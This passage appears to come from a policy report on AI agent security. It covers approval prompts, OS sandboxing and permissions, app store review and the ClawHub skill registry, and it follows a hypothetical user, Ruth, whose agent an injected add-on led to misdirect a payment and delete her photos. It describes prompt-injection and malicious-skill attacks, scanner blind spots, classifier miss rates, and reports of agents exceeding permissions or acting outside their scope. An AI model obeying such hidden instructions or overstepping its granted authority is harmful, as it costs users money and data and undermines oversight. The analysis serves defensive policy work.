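People can review an agent's requests more carefully when the question is worth their attention. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference is probably due to people rejecting safe plans because they want the work done differently, but it does at least show that they read the plans.

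The usual approval prompts contain little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews the designs in use and finds that the most informative ones, such as a plan summary or a before-and-after comparison of a changed file, accompany the rarest kinds of approval. Everyday prompts typically show one line of raw code, and some show only the question "Allow this action?"

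Several papers suggest ways to improve permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* tested prompts that offered limited permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. The 16 participants chose a limited permission 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo an action. Ruth might have stopped her agent if a prompt had told her it was about to delete the only copies of her photographs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the combined consequences of an agent's steps, because a step that looks harmless can complete a harmful sequence.

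The *Approve What, Exactly?* design ties each approval to a specific effect, so approving a payment to one account can't authorise a payment to another. In simulations, agents using it completed all 97 ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The paper's model of fatigue rests on assumed numbers, but it sensibly concludes that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. If AgentCo had kept only the prompts for new payees and permanent deletions, Ruth would have seen two, both about her losses.

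Safe defaults can remove the need for some decisions. An agent that starts without the power to delete files permanently protects people who never open its settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes a drawback of strict isolation, which is that someone has to configure each new capability before the agent can use it. That is one reason companies are turning to automated checks, though these also miss things. Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, but the classifier still missed 7%, down from 12%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants said they would let a model decide when to ask them, but only for low-stakes tasks.

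Automated checks also weaken the case for OpenAI's division of responsibility. A company can argue that a user who approved a payment shares the blame, at least if the prompt showed the relevant facts. That argument is much weaker when the company's own classifier approved the payment and the user never saw it.

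## What can operating systems and app stores enforce?

Agent makers build safeguards into their own products, but platform vendors can add limits from outside that still hold when the agent maker has been careless or a hidden instruction has taken over the model. Apple, Google and Microsoft restrict what a program can access while it runs, and their stores review apps before listing them. They designed both controls for apps that a person operates one step at a time.

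### How an operating system contains a program

On a traditional desktop computer, a program can do whatever the person running it can do. On Macs, for example, a photo editor used to have the same access to its user's email as the mail program, because both ran with the user's privileges (The Eclectic Light Company, *Why all this privacy protection?*, 2025).

A *sandbox* narrows this access. The operating system gives the app its own folder and a fixed list of other things it may reach, and refuses to let it open any other file. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* explains that the developer writes the list into the app's digital signature, so the user can't change it. A hidden instruction can't change it either. If hostile text leads the model to look for a password file outside these limits, the agent won't be able to open it.

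Every app on an iPhone and every app from Apple's Mac App Store runs in a sandbox. Mac programs from elsewhere, such as OpenClaw, don't have to.

For private data, macOS also relies on the user's consent. Since 2018, its Transparency, Consent and Control system has protected a growing list of places, which now includes the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive, external disks and backups. When a program tries to open something there, macOS identifies the app responsible for it and checks whether the user has already allowed that app access. If not, macOS normally shows a prompt and blocks the program if the user declines.

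Apple told developers in 2018 that the Mac's security model "relies on the user making security decisions". A user can decide by answering a prompt, which Apple calls consent, or by picking a file in an Open window or dragging it into an app, which Apple calls intent. Intent protects users better, because they hand over one file at the moment they want the app to use it. But it doesn't suit agents, because people use them to avoid finding files themselves. Ruth didn't want to look for the plumber's invoice and drag it into a window, so her agent needed access to her whole mailbox in advance.

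The permissions users grant are also broad. A Mac user who gives an app access to the Documents folder lets it read, change and delete the files there. macOS can check whether an agent has access to the folder, but not whether deleting photographs is part of the task the user gave it, such as paying a plumber.

Agents that run as typed commands can inherit access that a user granted for other work. On a Mac, users can type these commands in Terminal, an app for controlling the computer by text. The Eclectic Light Company notes that macOS applies Terminal's privacy settings to any command run in it. If a user has already given Terminal broad access, an agent started there gets the same access, and the user sees no prompt about the agent.

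### Two permissions that open almost everything

Full Disk Access removes most of these folder protections at once. An app that has it can read the user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. The app still can't open files the user's account can't open, but this limit does little to protect the user's own data.

Users have to add an app to the Full Disk Access list by hand, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) reports that apps usually have no good way to request this access or find out whether they have it. App makers therefore have to tell users which switch to turn on, and users may see only the app maker's explanation of why. Many apps end up with more access than they need. For example, Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, found a newsreader and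 an American football game on his own Mac's list.

Accessibility permission lets a program read what other apps display and press their buttons. It exists so that screen readers and similar tools can help people with disabilities. A related permission, automation, lets one app send commands to another. Apple requires the user's approval for both to stop apps from using them to get around its other protections, but an agent can do so once the user approves. For example, it can read email in the mail program's window without opening the mail files, and it can press Send. If the user is signed in to their bank, it can also operate the bank's website.

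| Control on a Mac | Who sets it | What an agent can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | The operating system and the file's owner | Whatever the user's account can open |
| Sandbox | The developer, within Apple's rules | The app's own folder and the items on its list |
| Folder consent | The user, by answering a prompt | Everything in that folder |
| Full Disk Access | The user, in System Settings | Most stored data, including mail and messages |
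| Accessibility | The user, in System Settings | What other apps display, and their buttons |

A dispute over Muse shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards who allowed what. Jason Aten, a writer for *Inc.* magazine, claimed that Muse had read and uploaded his Messages history without permission. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) explains that to do this, Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a setting inside Muse called the Messages Connector. Aten said that he had declined to connect Messages but later found the setting switched on. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the problem and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

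Heer found Aten's account confusing. If Muse could still read messages after Aten had withdrawn its access, as Aten seemed to suggest, macOS may have a security flaw. If the access was still on, as Johnson says, macOS worked as designed and the dispute is about the connector. Apple enforces Full Disk Access but doesn't control the connector, so a user who grants Full Disk Access and relies on the connector is trusting Meta.

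A Mac permission also cannot control what an agent does with accounts it reaches over the internet. The Associated Press reported in October that Muse had given a buyer a user's home address and arranged a pickup without the user's knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (2026), Meta linked the disclosure to permissions the user had granted when he connected his profile on Marketplace, Meta's second-hand sales service. Muse runs in Meta's cloud and Marketplace belongs to Meta, so Apple had little chance to intervene.

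### How Apple is tightening access

Before macOS 27 (Golden Gate), an attacker with Full Disk Access could grant further permissions by altering the database that records a user's privacy choices. Apple has now moved that database out of such an attacker's reach, according to the blog post *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*.

The same post describes new protection for the data folders of certain apps that don't use a sandbox. The author found that Terminal could no longer open the Firefox browser's profile folder. A browser profile can hold saved passwords and the files that keep someone signed in to websites, so the change helps protect against a hijacked agent. But Terminal could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager, because Apple protects only the apps on a list it chose. Some readers complained that they needed to edit Firefox's files themselves and couldn't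 find a way to opt out.

*macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes a third change. macOS used to ask the user when an app tried to read data belonging to another developer's app. Now it denies access unless the user finds the entry in the privacy settings and allows it. This removes a prompt that a tired user might approve without reading. However, macOS can still give the app a valid-looking location for data it can't open, so the app may not detect the cause of the failure and the user may not understand it.

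On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access too, citing AI agents as one reason. It said that some developers were using the permission to expose people's data "without users' full knowledge and understanding". In future, users could grant it only through "very explicit user action". Apple also pointed out that an app that reads someone's messages compromises the privacy of the people they write to. Those people cannot give or refuse consent through the prompts on Ruth's laptop.

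Apple gave no date or technical description for the change. Heer thought it might be as small as a more strongly worded dialog box, but he also feared it could seriously limit third-party apps and so favour Siri. Voorhees agreed that agents are risky but rejected Apple's statement that Full Disk Access exists for backup apps, because many popular Mac utilities depend on it.

Mac users were complaining about the number of prompts well before agents arrived. Six Colors (2024), a website about Apple, described an app that wouldn't launch until the user entered a password, even though the user had full administrator privileges. Requiring one demanding step for an unusually broad permission is more promising than adding another routine prompt, because people seem to look harder at rare requests, as Claude Code's users do with plans. But a company can guide a willing user through any number of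 steps, and the user might grant access months before anything goes wrong. Access that expired after a task would limit the damage more, though it would be inconvenient for a backup app.

A month later, in its annual report of November 3, Apple warned investors about agents "exceeding permissions, defying directions or resisting instructions" (quoted in Herrera, 2026, *Apple warns rogue AI agents could ‘conceal’ and ‘manipulate’*). According to EconoTimes, Apple also said that agents may be hard to control, test and audit, and that it may have limited ability to supervise those made by other companies. Apple's examples of actions that could be hard to undo were deleting data and completing a transaction, the two things that went wrong for Ruth.

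Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves if investors sue later. Apple's warning doesn't describe an incident involving an Apple agent, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that it had seen agents act outside their intended scope during testing. News outlets disagree about how closely Apple connected agents with liability. 每经网's *苹果发出警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Apple acknowledged it could face lawsuits if an outside agent got out of control. EconoTimes' *Apple Lists Legal Liability Among AI Risks* (2026) says the filing lists the two risks without linking them. On either reading, Apple, which reviews apps, has told investors that it may struggle to supervise apps of this kind.

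### Android and Windows

Android is stricter than macOS by default. It treats each app as a separate user of the device, so one app can't open another's private files, and apps must request sensitive permissions, such as location or contacts, while they are running. Like macOS, Android makes exceptions for accessibility tools and apps that need broad access to files. Criminals have long used malicious apps with accessibility access to operate victims' banking apps, and a hijacked agent could do much the same. Google's app store, Google Play, limits which apps may use accessibility access and requires developers to explain why they need it.

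Windows resembles the older Mac model, because an ordinary desktop program can open most of its user's files. For agents, Microsoft has been testing a feature called Agent Workspace, in which an agent works under its own account on a separate desktop. At first the agent could reach some of the user's folders by default. Microsoft reversed this in late 2025 after a public backlash and now requires consent, according to Chen (2026), in *Apple Fortifies macOS Full Disk Access Against AI Agents*. (The same article wrongly describes Apple's October plan as already in force.)

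Unlike consent prompts, a separate account lets the operating system tell the agent's actions from the user's. The system can then give the agent fewer rights and record its actions under its own name. According to Herrera, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants businesses to guard against agents as they would against insiders who might do harm, using controls that don't depend on the model. Microsoft recently announced tools to cut an agent's permissions or stop it if it behaves suspiciously. A similar tool on Ruth's laptop might have stopped the agent partway through deleting her photographs, if it had recognised the deletion as suspicious.

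### Why app review suits fixed software

Apple reviews an app before anyone installs it. The developer submits a finished version, describes its features and supplies a test account if the app needs one. Apple then scans the app for malware and a reviewer examines it, according to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*. Apple also reviews updates, according to its *App Review*. The guidelines make developers responsible for everything in their apps, including code from advertising and analytics companies, and forbid "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". If a developer tries to cheat, Apple can remove the app and bar the developer from publishing others.

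App review protects users only if the app they run behaves like the one the reviewer tried. Apple therefore prohibits apps from running code that changes what they or other apps do. For example, a calculator that passes review may not download new code the next day and become a gambling app.

An agent can change without an update from the store. Its maker can replace the model on a server, and the agent can write and run its own programs or load an add-on that didn't exist when the reviewer tested the agent. That add-on may consist entirely of English sentences, which a rule about code doesn't obviously cover. Apple wants new features "described with specificity", but no developer can list everything a general-purpose agent might do.

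"Vibe coding" apps, which build apps and websites from a description in ordinary language, ran into this problem first. In March 2026 Apple began blocking updates to some popular ones because they broke the rule on changing functions. In May, MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Apple was designing a system to allow agents while keeping its privacy and security standards. Apple was reportedly concerned about agents that deleted people's content, but the report gave no details of how the system would work.

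Apple's developer conference followed in June. That week, Apple revised its App Store guidelines to deal with another effect of AI, which is that people can now mass-produce apps of little use (Mendes, 2026, *Apple tightens App Store rules against apps that ‘do not add value’*).

Agents such as Muse and dots can largely avoid the app store rule about changing code after review. They do much of their work on computers in their makers' clouds, and a phone app can just pass messages between the user and the agent. Code that the agent writes in the cloud doesn't run on the phone, so the agent can change without any change to the app that the store reviewed.

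On October 16, Apple added guideline 2.5.19 against "bait-and-switch" apps, which behave one way during review and another way after approval. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, notes that Apple presented this as a clearer statement of an existing ban. The rule targets developers who deceive reviewers, and it wouldn't have helped Ruth. AgentCo hid nothing from PlatformCo, and its agent became dangerous only when she installed the add-on. AddOnDev's file did hide something, but it came from RegistryCo, and PlatformCo never reviewed it.

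Apple's treatment of small programs inside other apps is a closer precedent. PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure* describes guideline 4.7, which covers "mini apps" and games that run within a larger app without going through the usual review. The larger app's developer has to make sure that these programs follow Apple's rules. If PlatformCo treated add-ons the same way, AgentCo would have to check them or risk removal from the store, which would give it a strong reason to restrict where its users get add-ons. The rule wouldn't give Ruth a right to compensation, because it would be a condition of using the store, not a promise to customers.

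### How well review works

Apple and Google report that they reject many apps and close many developer accounts. Apple reviewed about 7.8 million submissions in 2024 and rejected about 1.9 million, or about a quarter. It closed 146,000 developer accounts in 2024 and, according to Rijo, 193,000 in 2025. Google reported blocking 2.36 million apps that broke its rules in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of developer accounts it banned fell from 158,000 to about 80,000.

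These figures measure activity and are little evidence of safety. Apple rejects apps for crashing or missing information as well as for being dangerous. A rise in closed accounts could mean that Apple is catching more fraud or that more people are attempting it, and Google's lower numbers are just as ambiguous. Judging how well review works would require knowing how many harmful apps pass it, which can't be determined from the companies' counts of what they stopped.

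In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, in both Apple's and Google's stores. In April it reported that the App Store's search suggestions and advertisements were leading people to such apps (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Apple says it had always banned these apps.

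A few dozen apps are a tiny share of the roughly two million in Apple's store, but the researchers were looking for only one kind of harm. Some of the apps may have hidden their purpose from reviewers, the tactic Apple's bait-and-switch rule prohibits. Concealment can't fully explain the failure, though, because the store's own search suggestions led to the apps.

Reviewers are also short of time. Apple's then chief executive, Tim Cook, said in June 2026 that developers were sending the App Store "well over 1,000 submissions" an hour. Apple said in a 2021 court case that it had about 500 human reviewers. If it still had 500, each working 40 hours a week, they would have about seven minutes per submission. Apple may have hired more since, and automated checks do part of the work, but a reviewer evidently can't spend days trying to trick an agent.

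A nudify app is also easier to judge than an agent, because a reviewer can find the harmful function by using the app. Ruth's agent would have passed that test, since it paid invoices correctly until it encountered a hostile add-on. Even then, it might have paid correctly on another attempt, because prompt injections don't always succeed.

Apple has sometimes responded to problems that app review missed by adding a run-time permission. Heer, discussing Full Disk Access, recalls how users discovered in 2012 that Path, a social networking app in Apple's store, was uploading their address books without asking. Apple then changed the iPhone's software so that apps needed the user's permission to read contacts. That worked better than asking reviewers to look harder, because the operating system could block every app in the same way. This approach is harder to repeat with agents, because they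 often already have permission for what they misuse.

### Whether stores have had to pay

US courts have generally refused to make app stores pay for harm done by other companies' apps. The closest case to Ruth's is *Diep v. Apple*. Hadona Diep downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from the App Store, and it stole her money. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case, holding that Section 230 barred most of her claims even though Apple had reviewed the app. Section 230 is a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

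An app store can lose Section 230 protection for its own statements and actions. In Diep's case, the court held that Section 230 didn't protect Apple from claims about its statements that the App Store was safe, but Diep and her fellow plaintiff hadn't set out those claims in enough detail. In a 2025 case about casino-style games, a federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 didn't shield Apple and Google from claims based on processing players' payments. The ruling let those claims go ahead but didn't decide whether the companies were liable.

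In the European Union, app stores' protection from liability is more conditional. A service that hosts other people's material is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly to keep that protection.

Under the reasoning in *Diep*, Ruth would probably lose if she sued PlatformCo in the United States for offering AgentCo's agent in its store. She might do better if she could show that PlatformCo had advertised every agent in its store as safe, or that a fault in its own operating system had let the agent reach her files without permission, but she has no evidence of either.

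### What a store could check in an agent

An app store can examine the program around an agent's model, which changes less often than the agent's actions, though it can't approve every future action. A reviewer could check whether the agent shows the account number before paying someone new, whether it can permanently delete files by default, and whether it keeps a log the user can read. Reviewers could test these ordinary features in minutes.

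Resistance to prompt injection needs a different kind of test. The store could automatically run a set of known attacks many times, and repeat them whenever the agent maker changed the model. Agent makers would have to tell the store about such changes, which the current rules on updates don't clearly require when the model runs on a server. Passing would be weak evidence that an agent can resist new attacks, for the same reason that Anthropic's own browser tests are weak evidence. The store could still use the tests to remove agents that fail against known attacks.

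Stores can also act after something goes wrong. If AgentCo's agent were found to be following hidden instructions, PlatformCo could immediately stop new downloads and warn existing users. Removing an agent from the store would have less effect if people could also use it through a web browser.

A rule that agents must show the payee's account number would have given Ruth a chance to stop the payment, and PlatformCo could impose it on every agent in its store. The rule wouldn't help someone who had installed OpenClaw from the internet. Apple already scans most Mac programs from outside its store for malware, so it could extend some checks to such software. But the scan looks for malicious code, and an agent like Ruth's contains none.

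## Who checks open-source add-ons?

Ruth lost her money and photographs because of an instruction hidden in an add-on that PlatformCo never reviewed. For open-source agents, the registry is mainly responsible for checking add-ons. The best-documented registry is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw and had almost no checks at the start of 2026.

### What an add-on can reach

Most add-ons on ClawHub are *skills*. A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, that tells the agent in ordinary language how to do a particular job. The folder may also hold scripts, which are small programs. Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found that 44.3% contained code, while the rest were plain language (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, 2026).

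Another kind of add-on uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and an industry foundation now governs. MCP connects the agent to a separate program, called a server, that offers it tools such as calendar search. The server may run on the user's laptop or on another company's computers. It sends the agent a description of each tool. The model reads these descriptions with the rest of its input, so they can carry hostile instructions too.

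An add-on usually gets all of the agent's authority because nothing separates the two. The model reads a skill's text together with the user's request and carries out both with the same tools. If the skill includes a script, the agent normally runs it under the user's account, with all of that account's access. A skill that is harmless in one agent can therefore be dangerous in another. Ruth's add-on could redirect a payment only because her agent could make payments.

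Agent makers can reduce this authority. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* notes that skills for Anthropic's Claude run within Anthropic's infrastructure, whereas OpenClaw's are files on the user's machine. OpenClaw offers a sandbox, but security researchers quoted by The Hacker News in February said that the default was full access to the system and that users had to turn the sandbox on.

### What happened at ClawHub

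*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that ClawHub launched without automatic scanning and without signatures to prove where a skill came from. Criminals soon took advantage. In early February, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked its findings himself. Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the skills, or 12%, were malicious. All but six seemed to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

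Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reported a higher figure, with malicious behaviour in about 17% of the skills the security company analysed in the first week of February. Koi's count covered every skill on the site, while Bitdefender didn't say how many it had analysed.

Clones also make such percentages unstable. Attackers republished the same skill under many slightly different names, and Bitdefender linked 199 skills to one account. If that account had uploaded another 199, the percentage would have jumped with no change in the number of attackers. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills in total, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%.

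OpenClaw first gave users a way to report suspicious skills. It then arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to scan every skill. OpenClaw approved skills that VirusTotal judged benign, attached a warning to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also had every active skill rescanned daily in case a benign one had become malicious.

OpenClaw later added ClawScan, its own reviewer, which uses an AI agent to weigh the results of other scanners and give a verdict. On June 1, OpenClaw announced that ClawScan would also use SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's description and its behavior. Each skill now comes with a Skill Card listing its publisher, its capabilities and ClawScan's findings. ClawHub has since added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent.

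Malicious skills made up a much smaller share in later counts. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 in April, or about 0.9%. In June, OpenClaw classified 206 of 67,453 as malicious, or 0.3%. The studies used different methods, and OpenClaw counted only skills that were still public, so the figures don't measure the decline precisely. But ClawHub was clearly removing malicious skills. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, and all 23 were labeled "malicious" or "suspicious".

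Some harmful skills still got past the checks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five that users could still download. One had received a "Pass" although it closely followed the pattern of more than 300 skills in the ClawHavoc campaign. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts that published them after Unit 42 reported them. These five may not have been the only ones, and the study ended before SkillSpector arrived. Unit 42, Koi and Bitdefender offer tools to protect against such skills, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger, but OpenClaw accepts that the problem was real.

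### From stolen passwords to paid advice

Most of the skills in the early attacks posed as useful tools, especially for cryptocurrency, and installed conventional malware that stole passwords, browser data and the keys to digital wallets. Some gave the attacker continuing control of the computer. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider.

Among the skills Unit 42 found, two made money in ways a virus scanner would not look for. One, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the links on that list. The links carried tracking codes that credited the publisher for referrals. The publisher could change the products at any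 time without updating the skill.

The harm in money-radar came from presenting its results as the agent's own advice, not from earning commission, which many honest websites do on products they recommend. A user who received a poor recommendation might never learn that someone had been paid for it. ClawHub's daily scans examined the skill's files, where the rule about links was stated in plain Chinese, but they could easily miss a change to a list on another website.

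The other skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. The operator could buy a new digital token cheaply before giving the agents any, then sell at a profit once the agents' activity had made the token look popular. This could harm both users and outside buyers, who might mistake the agents' purchases for real demand.

### Why scanners miss harmful instructions

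Traditional virus scanners look for files they have seen before or code that behaves like known malware, and a harmful skill may contain neither. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises a spreadsheet and ends by telling the agent to upload the file elsewhere for "validation". That instruction could be part of a real service or a theft. When OpenClaw adopted VirusTotal, it warned that a skill that used natural language to direct an agent to do harm "won't trigger a virus signature".

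Language models can read such sentences, and VirusTotal's service includes one. But they have to assess whether an instruction fits the skill's purpose, and scanners often disagree. OpenClaw found that VirusTotal, SkillSpector and its own code scanner all flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. SkillSpector flagged almost half the registry but only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of them.

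Based on these figures, ClawScan appears to have reserved its strongest verdict mostly for conventional malware. It labelled another 25,504 skills, or 38%, "suspicious". That category mixes possible attacks with legitimate skills that need a lot of access, so the low count of skills labelled malicious is a poor measure of how many contain harmful instructions. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026), which presents the same data, argues for several layers of checks instead of letting one scanner decide what to block.

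Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on skills known to be malicious or harmless. Scanners that used language models generally did better than those that relied only on fixed rules. The best overall was skill-vetter, a free tool that none of the registries in the study used. It missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The best scanner that a registry used missed 4.9% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones.

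Scanners often detected the harmful instruction but rated its severity too low to block the skill, or dismissed it in a later review. They often raised false alarms because they treated any use of passwords as suspicious, even when the skill plainly needed them. Clearer directions to skill-vetter's model improved its results in eight of nine settings, so some of these errors are fixable.

Even a small rate of false alarms matters when most skills are harmless. Suppose a registry has 65,000 skills and 1% (650) are malicious. At skill-vetter's error rates, the registry would miss about 45 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 4,050 harmless ones, so only about one flagged skill in eight would be malicious. If the registry blocked everything flagged, it would shut out thousands of honest authors. If it only warned users, most warnings would be false alarms, and users might learn to ignore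 them. Vetting a real registry is probably harder, because Yang and colleagues left ambiguous skills out of their test.

Open-source projects often rely on users to read one another's work, which could catch some of what scanners miss, but there is little sign of this at ClawHub. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the registry nearly doubled between March and June, to 65,175 skills, and that 78% had neither a star nor a comment. When two reviewers examined a sample of skills, ClawHub's scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of those the reviewers thought needed a closer look. Needing a closer look is a broader criterion than being malicious, and the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills.

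The top tenth of skills accounted for 47% of downloads, so a registry could cover nearly half of downloads by having people review about 6,500 skills. That would still be a lot of work for a free service, and it would miss new malicious skills that few people have downloaded.

### Mistakes by honest authors

An honest mistake can also make a skill dangerous. Li and colleagues looked for flaws through which a prompt injection could run commands on the user's computer, and confirmed that 315 skills had such a flaw in the skill author's own code. Of the skills whose outside software dependencies they could identify, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known flaw. However, an agent's input could reach the flaw in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

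They then tested 200 flagged skills with a working agent. The agent ran the attacker's planted command with 48.5% of them. In almost all of these cases, the agent's own software ran the command before the skill started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of the tests. A skill's author can do little about a weakness in the agent, but the agent's maker can fix it once for every skill. Investigators who always blamed the add-on in use would often blame the wrong person.

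### What other catalogues do

Browser makers and software registries have dealt with add-ons written by strangers for much longer. A browser extension must declare which websites and functions it needs, and the browser enforces those limits. Package registries such as npm and PyPI, which supply ready-made code to programmers, are more like ClawHub. Almost anyone can publish on them, and the code usually gets all the permissions of the program that uses it.

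| Catalogue | What an add-on can usually reach | Checks before listing | Response to a harmful add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension stores | The websites and functions it declares | Automated checks and some human review | Remove it and, in many cases, switch off installed copies |
| npm and PyPI | Whatever the program using it can reach | Few, since publishing is largely open | Remove it and publish warnings that programmers' tools can read |
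| ClawHub | Whatever the agent can reach | Automated scans | Hide or remove it and, in serious cases, ban the author |

Ian Ahl, a security researcher quoted in The Hacker News, argued that a malicious extension compromises one system, while a malicious skill may compromise every system the agent has credentials for. This understates what extensions can do, since one with permission to read every website can also read the user's bank pages. But browsers at least let users give an extension narrower access, and most skills run without that option.

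*Signing* would let users verify that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody had altered it since. npm and PyPI both support a form of this. Ruth's agent could have rejected the altered add-on if a thief had taken over AddOnDev's account but not the signing key. Signing would not have helped if AddOnDev was the thief, because the harmful add-on would have had a valid signature.

Checking *publisher identity* would deal better with a dishonest author. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone with an old enough account on the code-sharing site GitHub can publish. The age requirement makes throwaway accounts less convenient but doesn't reveal who is behind them. If RegistryCo had verified AddOnDev's legal name, Ruth might have had someone to sue. Verification would drive away honest authors who want to stay anonymous, but a registry could keep more of them by requiring it only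 for skills that handle money or passwords. It could also limit how many skills a new account may publish, since a few publishers were responsible for most of the 627 malicious skills found in April.

*Limited permissions* would reduce the harm from both malicious and badly written skills. A skill for paying bills doesn't need to delete photographs, so AgentCo could have disabled deletion while Ruth's agent was using the skill. The payment is harder to protect because the skill must be allowed to make payments. AgentCo would need a separate rule, such as requiring the agent to take account numbers only from the invoice.

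*Recall* means disabling already installed copies. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how ClawHub can hide or revoke a listing, but not how it would disable or delete a copy on someone's laptop. Koi's tool compares a user's installed skills with Koi's list of malicious ones, but it only helps users who know to install it. A recall would have come too late for Ruth unless someone had already reported the add-on, but it could protect the next person.

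### Who accepts responsibility

Under their usual terms, add-on authors accept almost no responsibility. According to a publishing guide on ClawHub, the registry puts every skill under MIT-0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use and change the work for free. The licence supplies the work "as is" and disclaims the author's liability for damage. Such a disclaimer wouldn't normally protect an author who committed fraud, so it wouldn't help AddOnDev if AddOnDev was the thief.

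OpenClaw can remove add-ons from its registry but doesn't guarantee that the ones it lists are safe. Its *Acceptable Usage* bans hidden requirements, deceptive payment schemes and tools that spend money without clear human approval. OpenClaw says it may remove listings, block downloads and ban authors who break these rules. Its *Security Audits* warns users that an audit is no guarantee and that a "Pass" doesn't replace their own judgement. OpenClaw doesn't maintain or repair other people's skills, and its *Security* directs anyone who finds a flaw in a skill to that skill's publisher.

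Agent makers pass much of the remaining responsibility to users. OpenClaw tells users in its documentation to treat skills written by strangers as untrusted code and read them before turning them on. Among commercial companies, Anthropic makes users responsible for all actions its services take for them, and OpenAI does much the same in its terms.

Reading a skill written only in plain language is more realistic than reading a program. But Ruth would have had to recognise a hidden instruction that professional scanners might miss. A warning label might not have helped her much either. ClawHub put a "suspicious" label on *nvidia-nemoclaw*, an add-on for running OpenClaw more securely, partly because its listing didn't mention the credentials it needed. A consumer can't easily tell whether such a label indicates an attack or an incomplete listing.

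OpenClaw's warnings also conflict with its reasons for scanning. In June it said that users "need to trust" that someone has thoroughly vetted the skills they install. A registry can reasonably refuse to guarantee that every skill is safe, but if it encourages people to rely on its checks, it has a weaker case for refusing responsibility when it does them carelessly.

### Volunteers and the companies that profit

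There is a good case for not making volunteers pay for every loss their add-ons cause. They give their work away, often can't afford insurance, and don't know which accounts a stranger will connect to an agent. Full liability would lead many honest authors to stop publishing, while thieves would carry on under false names. EU law already treats some non-commercial open-source software more leniently. This case covers honest mistakes, but not hiding instructions or steering users towards products for undisclosed commission. Even an unpaid author can reasonably be expected to correct or withdraw an add-on after learning of a serious flaw.

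The case for making whoever profits from the catalogue pay for security is that add-ons attract customers by making an agent more useful. A company that gains from this can fund checks and spread the remaining losses across its customers. It can also check a skill once for everyone, which takes much less work than having thousands of users read the same file.

But it isn't always clear who profits. ClawHub's skills are free, and OpenClaw is now run by a non-profit foundation. Companies that sell access to AI models earn money when people use OpenClaw, but they don't choose its add-ons. If the law made a free registry pay for every harmful skill, the registry might close or accept skills only from large publishers. Users might then turn to sites with fewer checks. SkillsMP, for example, indexes more than four million skill files and runs no scanner, according to Yang and colleagues.

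Holding only the registries that scan liable would be even worse, because it would reward registries for not scanning. A better rule would require every registry to take basic precautions, such as scanning new skills, acting quickly on reports and warning people who had installed a harmful one. A small non-profit could meet these duties without insuring every user.

A commercial agent maker can reasonably bear more of the cost, because it decides where its agent gets add-ons and what they can do once installed. AgentCo, which sells the agent, let it load an add-on from RegistryCo and let that add-on access Ruth's bank account and files. If AgentCo had to pay for losses like hers, it would have a reason to fund RegistryCo's checks, choose a safer registry or give add-ons less access.

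## When may a platform or website block an agent?

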